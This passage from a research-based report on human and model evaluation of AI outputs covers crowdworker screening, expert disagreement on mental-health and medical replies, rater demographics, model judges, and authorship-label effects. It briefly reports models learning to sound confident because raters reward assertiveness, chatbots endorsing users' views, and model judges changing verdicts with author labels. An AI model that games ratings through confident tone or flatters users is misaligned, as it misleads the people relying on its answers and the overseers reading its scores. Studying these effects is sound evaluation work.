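A team could also test crowdworkers first and keep only the best. Zhang and colleagues tried this for document summaries. In a short test, 200 Mechanical Turk workers each rated three summaries on six qualities, such as faithfulness to the document, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. Of the 200 workers, 62 failed a simple check on whether they were reading the instructions, and 26 did well enough to continue. Of those 26, 12 completed the next stage, which was about an hour of further rating. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker kept.

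The 12 workers who passed the screening agreed with one another at least as well as experts did. In the hour-long task, the two workers who agreed most had a kappa of 0.55, while no two of three researchers who did the same task exceeded 0.27. In a later task, eight of the 12 compared summaries with a reference version. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who had not gone through the screening.

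It is much less clear that the remaining workers' scores were right. Zhang and colleagues compared them with expert judgements on 50 questions from that later task and found a correlation of 0.03. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers' scores could match the experts' fairly well or tend to run opposite to them. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts', also with a wide interval.

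Screening mainly removes careless raters, but averaging the ratings would reduce their errors anyway. Screening can reduce an error that raters share only if the test contains examples of it. A team screening crowdworkers to rate replies to people in distress should therefore include test replies that are warm and well written but fail to ask about a plan for suicide. Raters who overlook that omission would pass a test that contained only obviously good and bad replies.

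### Confident answers

Crowdworkers can also pay attention and still miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers from Prolific check model answers for ten kinds of error, while a separate group scored the answers' overall quality. As an attention check, they sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different request. Raters marked it down more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also tended to report more factual errors in these misplaced answers, even though the mismatch doesn't affect whether an answer's facts are true. Raters seem to have let a bad impression affect their other judgements.

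Hosking and colleagues then varied the tone by instructing models to answer either assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously and with uncertainty. They hid these instructions from the raters. Because tone might change how many errors an answer contained, the three researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones.

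Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness correlated strongly with overall quality scores, at 0.68. Raters may reward confidence, or better answers may be more confident, but in either case a model trained on such scores may learn to sound confident.

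The experts in this study were its authors. Two of the three worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models were among those tested, so they count as internal experts. All three also knew the hypothesis, and they acknowledge this in part when they call their ratings not strictly unbiased. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, which take care to check more than professional training. The study is therefore better evidence about careful checking than about expertise. It can't show whether a confident tone also sways experts, because it used their ratings as the standard.

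### Literary prose before and after fine-tuning

GPT-2's stories were poor enough that teachers could easily see their faults. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested much stronger models. The raters were 28 writers from top US programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the main graduate degree in creative writing, and 516 college-educated general readers from Prolific. Each comparison paired a human excerpt of up to 450 words with one by AI, both imitating the same well-known author. Without knowing which excerpt was by AI, raters chose the better-written one or, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style.

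In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received detailed instructions and 20 sample passages. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further, on the complete works of each author. The table gives the odds ratio for choosing the AI excerpt, where 1 means no preference, and the corresponding share of choices:

| Raters | Prompted AI, style | Prompted AI, quality | Fine-tuned AI, style | Fine-tuned AI, quality |
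|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios look more extreme than the percentages because each one divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which is the same as squaring the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. For example, 74% against 26% gives odds of about 2.86, which square to about 8.2. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the percentages for the fine-tuned model, and the other percentages come from the same conversion.

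Before fine-tuning, MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writing on quality, while general readers mildly preferred the AI's, so the choice of raters would have determined which was judged better. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's, and the gap between them on quality shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning covered only 30 of the 50 authors and one of the three models.

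Fine-tuning seems to have removed features that only the trained readers disliked. Detection software flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. MFA-trained readers chose a prompted excerpt less often the more strongly the software flagged it, and this association was much weaker among general readers. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the association. The trained readers may have disliked the prose itself or recognised it as AI-written.

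The MFA-trained readers had also written the human excerpts, though none of them judged their own. They may have wanted human writers to win, or favoured the kind of prose that their programmes teach. Even so, they preferred the fine-tuned AI's excerpts to their colleagues'. They also agreed with one another much more than general readers did. For the quality of prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 among the MFA-trained readers and 0.08 among general readers.

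General readers can be the right people to ask despite their low agreement, for example when a publisher wants to know what will sell. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by AI and by people, and 54% preferred the AI's. A mistranslation is wrong even if most readers like it, but it is harder to call a sentence in a novel wrong when most readers like it.

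### Why experts and crowds differ

Experts and crowds look for different things in an answer. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) collected criteria for judging answers about nutrition and maths teaching from ten experts (dietitians and maths teachers), ten lay people who had used such services, and five language models. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. One model's criterion was a detailed assessment of the added sugar and its potential impact. An answer could meet the lay user's and the model's criteria and still recommend a cereal that the dietitian would reject.

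Lay users wrote more criteria about layout and plain language, which matter to people who have to use the answer. All three groups' criteria became more alike once they had read some model answers, because everyone started to respond to those answers. A team that wants its clinicians' own standards should therefore ask for them before showing any answers. Szymanski and colleagues compared the criteria but not the ratings they would produce, so their study can't show that experts' criteria make ratings more accurate.

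Crowdworkers also tend to judge how a text is written more than what it says. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elizabeth Clark and others that found this on Mechanical Turk. They also cite work in which crowdworkers had great difficulty judging whether a text was useful or repeated itself, but were suitable for judging other qualities. This fits the translation results, where the worst faults in the machine translations were in meaning.

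Some crowdworkers read too fast. In Karpinska and colleagues' experiments, about 42% of ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, while the teachers averaged 70 seconds on human stories. On one of the three days, removing the fast workers raised the average coherence score for human stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. The teachers slowed down to 87 seconds for GPT-2's stories because they were trying to work out what the author had meant, while the crowdworkers' average fell from 135 seconds on human stories to 92 on GPT-2's. The crowdworkers' averages are higher than the teachers' but don't reliably measure reading time, since many workers accept several tasks at once and leave them open.

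More time wouldn't close the whole gap between general readers and MFA-trained readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded general readers who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison, and required everyone to explain their choices in writing. The remaining general readers still preferred prompted AI prose that the MFA-trained readers rejected.

The gap between crowdworkers and experts also depends on how subtle the remaining errors are. Almost anyone can reject a garbled translation, so the two groups agree about it. When a translation is fluent but some of the meaning is wrong, experts notice errors that crowdworkers often miss. If a model improves further, experts may also stop finding faults, as the MFA-trained readers seem to have done with much of the fine-tuned prose. A check of crowdworkers against experts therefore goes out of date when the model changes. If the team's crowdworkers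 matched its clinicians on an old chatbot that made obvious mistakes, the team should repeat the comparison on replies from the new one.

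## Experiments on emotional, medical and safety answers

A psychiatrist who rates a reply to someone in distress has no source text to check it against, as a translator does, and rarely learns what the person did next. On such topics, researchers mostly have to judge experts by whether they agree with one another, and experts have agreed much better in some studies than in others.

### Empathy in everyday conversations

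Kumar and colleagues found fairly good agreement among experts. They collected 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Each dataset had its own framework, a set of questions about what makes a message supportive. The four frameworks contain 21 questions in total. Three experts gave 3,150 ratings, crowdworkers gave 2,844, and three language models gave 3,150.

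The experts were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. All three co-wrote the paper, so they count as internal experts, although they weren't rating their own product. The table gives weighted kappas for six of the questions. The last two columns show how well the crowd's average and one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, each agreed with the experts' median rating.

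| Question about the supporter's response | Between pairs of experts | Crowd and experts | Gemini and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it explore the person's feelings? | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Does it give practical advice? | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Would it make the person feel understood? | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Does it express warmth or concern? | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
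| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The crowdworkers recognised warmth and relevance about as well as the experts but did much worse on most other questions. They also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, which looks like an error the crowdworkers shared.

Crowdworkers often misread dismissive responses. In 48% of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the response validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. One supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts found dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone has. Four crowdworkers each read it differently, as validating, understanding, encouraging the person to say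 more, and dismissive.

The 48% figure may exaggerate the gap, because one crowdworker's rating was enough to count and some conversations had as many as 11 crowdworkers but only three experts. The median number of crowdworkers was also three, though, so the extra raters probably don't explain most of the gap. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers gave supporters credit for meaning well, while experts rated what the supporters wrote.

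Up to an hour of training with feedback didn't bring crowdworkers up to the experts' level on the question about exploring feelings, where their kappa with the experts was only 0.51. Averaging ratings didn't help enough either, though each average covered only a few people.

Lay people may still be able to tell better responses from worse ones. In a later experiment, participants reliably recognised responses that followed the norms of empathic communication as more empathic (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*). If lay people can do this, their generosity matters less when a team only wants to compare two chatbots.

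### Three psychiatrists with three standards

Experts agreed far less about AI replies to messages about mental health problems. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote the users' messages, which covered suicide, psychosis, addiction, ADHD and other problems. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes with a shared rubric, then separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities without knowing which model had written it.

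| Quality | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |

The other four qualities fell between active listening and boundaries. Jafari and colleagues treat anything under 0.40 as poor, so a single psychiatrist's ratings were poor on every quality.

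Averaging ratings from more psychiatrists would be more reliable. The ICC for the average of k raters is k × ICC₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC₁), where ICC₁ is the ICC for a single rater. With all qualities pooled, ICC₁ was 0.269, so a team would need nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent". It would need 32 to reach that threshold for boundaries alone.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous topics. Their scores were on average 0.60 points away from their shared mean on replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 on replies about self-harm, compared with 0.46 on ADHD. They disagreed as much about replies on hallucinations as about those on suicide. The 0.14-point gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26) but small for a five-point scale.

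Much of the disagreement was consistent. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%. In interviews afterwards, the three described different ideas of what a reply should do:

- Psychiatrist A put safety first and asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Replies that avoided harm generally passed, even if they offered little help. A's scores averaged 4.19.
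- Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and look for help. B considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the person close the chat. B's average was 3.76.
- Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know, and therefore wanted it to be explicit about its limits. C's average was 3.64.

These outlooks led to the most disagreement over boundaries. C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, and C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. On average, A scored boundaries 1.7 points higher than C did.

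Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement is principled and that more practice or discussion would only hide it. They object to averaging because a score halfway between A's and C's reflects neither psychiatrist's judgement. The interviews support their conclusion for boundaries, but less clearly for the other qualities. The psychiatrists explained their scores after they had finished rating, so they may have come up with some of their reasons afterwards. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have scored the same reply differently a second time.

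One of the paper's arguments for a consistent outlook seems to rest on a misreading. In the rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, and C gave the highest scores on both harm questions, averaging about 4.75. So C apparently found the replies safer than the other two psychiatrists did, though also less adequate. Jafari and colleagues take the high scores to mean that C saw the most danger in the replies.

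### Why the two panels differed

Kumar and colleagues' three experts agreed with each other much more than the three psychiatrists did. The experts' median Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55, while the psychiatrists' pooled alpha was 0.15. Both papers used the same statistic and the same panel size, so neither explains the difference.

However, the two studies asked different questions. Kumar and colleagues often asked what a response did, such as whether it contained advice, while Jafari and colleagues mostly asked how good it was. Experts should find it easier to agree on what a response did, and both studies provide some support for this. Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed most about advice and questions, and Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists agreed most about active listening, which the rubric defined partly by paraphrasing and follow-up questions.

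But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kumar and colleagues' experts also agreed moderately on whether a response would make someone feel understood, which requires judgement. The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, even though anyone can see whether a reply contains a disclaimer.

The wording of the rubric may have contributed to that result. It gave a 2 to replies that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 to replies that stated the AI's role clearly and recommended professional care. A reply that recommended a doctor but never mentioned that it came from an AI fit neither description, so A and C could each defend their score. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed much more if they had answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the disclaimer and one about the referral. They would still have disagreed about whether a chatbot needs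 a disclaimer, but the developer could have settled that as a matter of policy.

The replies may also have varied less in quality than those in Kumar and colleagues' study, which deliberately included high- and low-scoring responses, all written by ordinary people. Jafari and colleagues used recent AI models, and C's harm scores suggest that few of the replies were dangerous. A narrow range of quality lowers the ICC even if raters are equally accurate. Suppose raters' errors have a variance of 0.5. If the true scores have a variance of 1.0, the ICC is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.67. If almost all the replies are decent and the variance is only 0.2, the ICC is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29. This could explain much of the poor agreement on harm, but not a consistent gap of 1.7 points on boundaries.

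When there are only three experts, the choice of experts matters a great deal. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks, which made disagreement more likely. Kumar and colleagues' experts all studied communication, and two had worked closely together. Working together doesn't seem to have raised agreement much, since the median kappas for the three pairs were all between 0.54 and 0.60. But three researchers from one field may still share assumptions that a psychiatrist would question.

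Five clinicians will probably agree fairly well on whether a reply asked about a plan for suicide, but less well on whether it handled the answer properly. A team should report their agreement separately for each question and each chatbot. The psychiatrists disagreed more about boundaries in GPT-5's replies than in any other model's, and they disagreed most about empathy in Grok-4's.

### Where physicians disagree in HealthBench

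HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, draws on many more experts. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The physicians wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, so OpenAI can score a new model without asking the physicians to read its answers.

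To check the grader, OpenAI also had physicians apply 34 of the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In each case, usually two physicians judged whether one answer to a conversation met one criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases, slightly less often than the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI.

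Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much of the variation in these marks came from each source:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| The physician being generally strict or lenient | 2.4% |
| The criterion being generally easy or hard to meet | 15.8% |
| Everything specific to the case | 81.8% |

Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. There was also no reliable difference between any two medical specialties.

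The case-specific share includes both disagreement and real differences between answers, such as when both physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't. With two physicians per case, a disagreement rate of 22.5% corresponds to roughly 62% of the total variation, so about a quarter of the case-specific share is probably not disagreement. After that quarter is removed, general strictness or leniency would still account for only about 4% of the disagreement.

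This looks inconsistent with Jafari and colleagues' results, where one psychiatrist was consistently half a point stricter than another. The rating format may partly explain this, since a narrow yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for general strictness than a five-point scale for empathy. The physicians may also have different outlooks that affect only certain cases. For example, a doctor who is cautious about suicide and relaxed about diet would not look strict on average. Such disagreements would count as case-specific, but so would careless mistakes. Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate the two because no physician marked the same case twice.

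Missing information was one of the few things that predicted disagreement. For some of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded whether there was any uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where important context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where medicine had no clear answer. The difference for missing information is large, but it explains only about 3% of the overall variation in disagreement.

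Psychiatrist B described a similar problem to Jafari and colleagues. Raters have to imagine who will receive a reply, and may imagine different people. A team could reduce this by showing its clinicians the whole conversation instead of only the last message, along with any other details about the user that the chatbot had. The team shouldn't add details that the chatbot lacked, because the clinicians would then judge the reply on information the chatbot couldn't have used. If the user's message is too vague, the team can add a rubric item on whether the chatbot asked for the missing information.

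### What users like and what clinicians notice

Users can like replies that would worry clinicians. Chi and colleagues measured three things an emotionally supportive reply can do: soothe the user, reframe the situation by offering another way to see it, and endorse the user's view of what happened and who is to blame. If someone writes that their sister ruined a holiday on purpose, a reply can comfort them without agreeing that she meant to.

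The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two models rated the replies. Both roles gave more soothing replies than the default version, but the friend endorsed the user's view more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite.

Chi and colleagues then asked 94 American adults on Prolific to rate 90 of the replies. These lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also used a simplified version of the rubric to look for the three kinds of behaviour. Two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the same replies. Both annotators found endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters noticed it in 18 of these, or 60%. The lay raters detected 86% of the soothing and 67%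 of the reframing.

With only 30 instances, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from 42% to 75%. The annotators also found endorsement hard to judge, and the kappa between them was only 0.40. The 30 instances were the ones they agreed on, so these were probably among the clearer ones, but the lay raters still missed many.

Endorsement isn't always bad, since a user who blames their sister for ruining a holiday may be right. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and their lay raters read about other people's problems instead of their own, so the study doesn't show that participants were wrong to like the friend's replies. But it does show that a developer can't learn from a high helpfulness score how often its chatbot takes the user's side.

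Experts can also misjudge how a response feels to its recipient. In one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, the people who had asked for support rated the responses they received. Across six questions, crowdworkers agreed with these recipients more than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may simply both have rated generously out of politeness, but the result is still a reason to ask people like the recipients as well as clinicians.

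### Raters' backgrounds and safety

Asking "people like them" is hard because users differ from one another. Researchers can study how these differences affect safety ratings with Google's DICES dataset. Aroyo and colleagues recruited American crowdworkers from three age groups and four ethnic groups, aiming for equal numbers in each combination, and dropped 19 people for careless work. The remaining 104 each rated all 350 conversations, so differences between the groups' ratings can't come from one group having seen worse conversations.

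White raters were more likely to agree with one another than raters in other groups were, and multiracial raters were less likely to. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), an analysis of DICES and a related set of ratings from the United States and India, found that ethnicity, gender and age affected ratings in combination. For example, the effect of age could depend on a rater's ethnicity and gender. The effect of raters' backgrounds also depended on how harmful the conversation was.

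A crowd's overall rating can hide differences between groups of raters. Suppose 30 of 104 raters find a joke unsafe, and 20 of those 30 belong to the group it mocks. The joke would still be rated safe by a wide majority. Five experts might also rate it safe, especially if none of them belongs to that group.

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) compares how experts and a varied group of raters judged the safety of images and their prompts. When all the experts called an example unsafe, young Black women tended to agree with them, while young East Asian men gave lower harm scores. High agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that everyone who sees an answer will find it safe, or unsafe.

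A company that relied only on its own staff would also miss cases like the 4% of DICES conversations that a majority of crowdworkers rated unsafe but Google's in-house experts rated safe.

The evidence on particular groups is limited. DICES has only 13 multiracial raters, and on average fewer than ten people in each combination of age and ethnicity, so a few unusual individuals can change a group's result. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere differences in belief from mistakes. Age and ethnicity are also only rough guides to experience. A team testing replies to people with violent partners would learn more from people who have lived through abuse than from a crowd with the right mix of ages.

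### Model judges in place of crowdworkers

Model judges are cheap, so they are mainly an alternative to crowdworkers. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Gemini's ratings were closer to the experts' than the crowdworkers' were on 18 of the 21 questions, all except those on warmth, relevance and fluency. But Gemini had the advantage of instructions that explained each framework and included three examples with the experts' scores. Some of its success therefore came from the experts, and crowdworkers might have done better with the same help.

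Gemini's median kappa with the experts was 0.60, but on whether a response dismissed someone's emotions it was only 0.17, barely better than the crowd's 0.12. A team that checked only the median would conclude that Gemini judges almost as well as an expert, then use it to look for dismissive replies, which it can't reliably find.

On endorsement, Chi and colleagues' model judges agreed more closely with the experts' average than the lay average did, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 compared with 0.41. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested a much older model judge. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers in their own field. The judge preferred the same answer as the dietitians 68% of the time and the same answer as the psychologists 64% of the time, when guessing would have given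 about 50%.

Even a good judge needs to be checked against experts, but the check shows less when the experts disagree. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Two physicians disagreed about a criterion in 22.5% of cases, and a judge can match only one of them when that happens. No judge could therefore match more than about 89% of the physicians' individual marks, and one that reached this limit could still have sided with the wrong physician in every disagreement.

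Borgohain and Mariathas suggest scoring judges separately on the cases where physicians agree and those where they don't. A low score on the agreed cases means the judge is making mistakes, while its score on the disputed cases mostly shows which physicians it resembles. This check can't reveal errors that the experts and the judge share, and Chi and colleagues warn that model judges may have the same blind spots as the models whose replies they rate.

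A judge trained on the psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries would apply a standard between A's and C's that neither of them would accept. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start, keeping their ratings separate, and sending the replies they disagree about to a person for review. The team could then compare its judge with each clinician. If the judge's scores match one clinician's much more closely than the others', someone at the company has to decide whether the chatbot should meet that clinician's standard.

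## Experiments that change only the stated author

Researchers can measure the label effect most fully by taking texts by both people and AI and showing each one under both source labels. Suppose the team does this with replies from human counsellors and from its chatbot, and gets these average ratings on a 5-point scale:

| | Label says human | Label says AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 3.8 | 3.5 |
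| AI text | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The AI text scores 0.3 points higher than the human text under either label, and the AI label lowers either text's score by 0.3 points. With only truthful labels, the counsellors and the chatbot would both score 3.8. The team would conclude that their replies were equally good, although the chatbot's were better.

The label lowers the ratings of both texts by the same amount here. If it lowered the AI text's rating by 0.5 points and the human text's by 0.1, the effect of the label would depend on the text, which statisticians call an interaction.

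Half of the table requires false labels, which a team can avoid by comparing raters who see truthful labels with raters who see none. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) did this with human and AI answers to popular questions. Participants preferred the AI's answers overall, but much less so when they knew the source. This design never puts an AI label on human text, so it can't show whether the label would hurt human text as much.

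### Replies to patients and people in distress

*AI can help people feel heard* (2024), by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, reports an early experiment that separated the effect of the actual author from that of the stated author. Participants described a difficult situation of their own and received a response. AI-written responses made participants feel more heard than human ones, but participants felt less heard when they believed a response came from AI. Later studies of medical and personal advice found a similar pattern.

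Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. The members read replies to three invented patients, who asked about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians had written one reply to each message and GPT-3.5 another. Replies carried a label naming a human author, a label naming AI, or no label, regardless of who or what had written them.

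On a 5-point scale, respondents were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the human label, and by 0.09 compared with no label. This effect is small, with 78% of respondents satisfied when replies were labeled as AI-written and 82% when they were labeled as human-written. The AI label didn't reliably lower satisfaction more when the message was about cancer. There were only six replies, so the AI's 0.30-point advantage may not hold for others.

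*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) used many more texts: 65 questions from a medical forum on Reddit, each with an answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 crowdworkers read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.65 for empathy when falsely labeled as a physician's and 3.30 when labeled as a chatbot's. The physicians' answers averaged 2.58 and 2.33 under the same two labels.

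The physicians were answering strangers on a forum, which probably made their answers shorter and less personal than replies to their own patients. The label effect may also be overstated, because Ruben and colleagues excluded anyone who misremembered the stated author, leaving 978 people who saw the physician label but only 476 who saw the chatbot label. If the groups started out about equal, many more people were excluded from the chatbot groups, and those who remained may have paid unusual attention to the label. The physician label also conveys medical training as well as human authorship. Labelling comparison replies "written by a counsellor" would create the same problem.

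In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 participants rated advice to a friend facing a break-up. People wrote half of the 100 texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half, and the researchers had picked the ones that earlier readers found most human. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 for overall quality with a human label, 4.08 with no label and 3.91 with an AI label. The human advice averaged 3.64, 3.60 and 3.52, in the same order. The researchers report no significant label effect, because the p-value was 0.038 and their threshold was 0.01. The averages differ in the same direction as in the medical studies.

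The results of the three studies can be put on the same footing:

| Texts and question | AI text's lead under the same label | Cost of the AI label | AI's lead with truthful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient messages, satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Relationship advice, overall quality | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Medical forum, trust | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Medical forum, empathy | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

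The last column is the first minus the second. Truthful labels removed roughly 30 to 45% of the AI's lead, but the AI stayed ahead in every case. If a chatbot's replies were only 0.1 points better than the counsellors', any of these label effects would make them look worse.

Labelling some answers as AI-written may also make the human ones look better by contrast. In *Revealing the source* (Jain, Pareek and Carlbring, 2024), a group rated replies to ten personal problems, believing that human counsellors had written them all. Six months later, 111 of the 140 participants rated the replies again, now knowing which were ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's scores barely changed, while the human replies' scores rose. Participants had believed that these replies were human both times, so that belief alone can't explain the rise. The contrast with ChatGPT's replies may explain it, but nobody rated the replies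 twice without learning the source, so the scores might have changed anyway.

### Creative writing

The largest body of evidence concerns fiction and poetry. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Most participants read writing by ChatGPT, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. According to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's school, Michigan Ross, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, or about 0.3 points for a story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7.

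The researchers tried to reduce the penalty by changing the narrator's perspective, describing the AI in more human terms, and presenting the work as a collaboration between a person and AI. None of these helped reliably. In the last experiment, the AI label also lowered ratings of prize-winning stories written by people, so weak AI writing can't explain the penalty.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, had raters choose between texts instead of scoring them. The human texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. GPT-4 retold the incident in 30 of those styles, and raters chose the version that fitted each style better. Some raters saw no author labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped.

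| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin measure bias as the difference between results with reversed labels and with true labels, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models. For a team that wants to know how true labels would affect its results, the relevant comparison is between true labels and no labels. GPT-4 lost 7.5 points among people and 19.6 among models when true labels were added. People's slight preference for GPT-4's versions disappeared, while the models went from no preference to a strong preference for Queneau's.

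The models often changed their reasons when the label changed. In one pair of science fiction passages, Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words when they were correctly labelled as human-written, and criticised the same words as excessive when they were labelled as AI-written. In a second study, with 14 models as both writers and judges, reversing the labels changed the judges' choice of text in 32.5% of cases. A team that uses a model judge to compare its chatbot with human counsellors should therefore remove any mention of the source from what the judge reads.

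Results from one of the 30 styles suggest that labels influence people less when they can check the answer, though the numbers are small. The style forbade the letter "e", and GPT-4 used it nine times. With true labels, 12 of 31 people still chose GPT-4's version, but only 6 of 33 did when it was labeled as Queneau's. The models chose GPT-4's version 11 times out of 38 with true labels, and 23 times out of 36 when it was labeled as Queneau's.

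The human label in this experiment named Queneau, so part of its effect may have come from his fame. The researchers repeated the test with neutral labels such as "Human-authored" and found a similar bias, but only in models. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) notes the same problem in an earlier poetry experiment, where the human label also named a known poet.

### Small, absent and positive effects

Some experiments found no penalty for text labeled as written by AI. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words and showed each of 254 participants one of them. On a 7-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named Claude and 4.37 when no author was named. None of the differences was statistically significant.

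This result doesn't contradict the 16 larger experiments. The gap between the human and AI labels was 0.20 points, about 4% of the human-labelled score, which is not far from 6.2%. The sample was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. The experiment did detect an effect of the label on how long participants thought the author had spent on the story, about 148 minutes for the human and about six for Claude.

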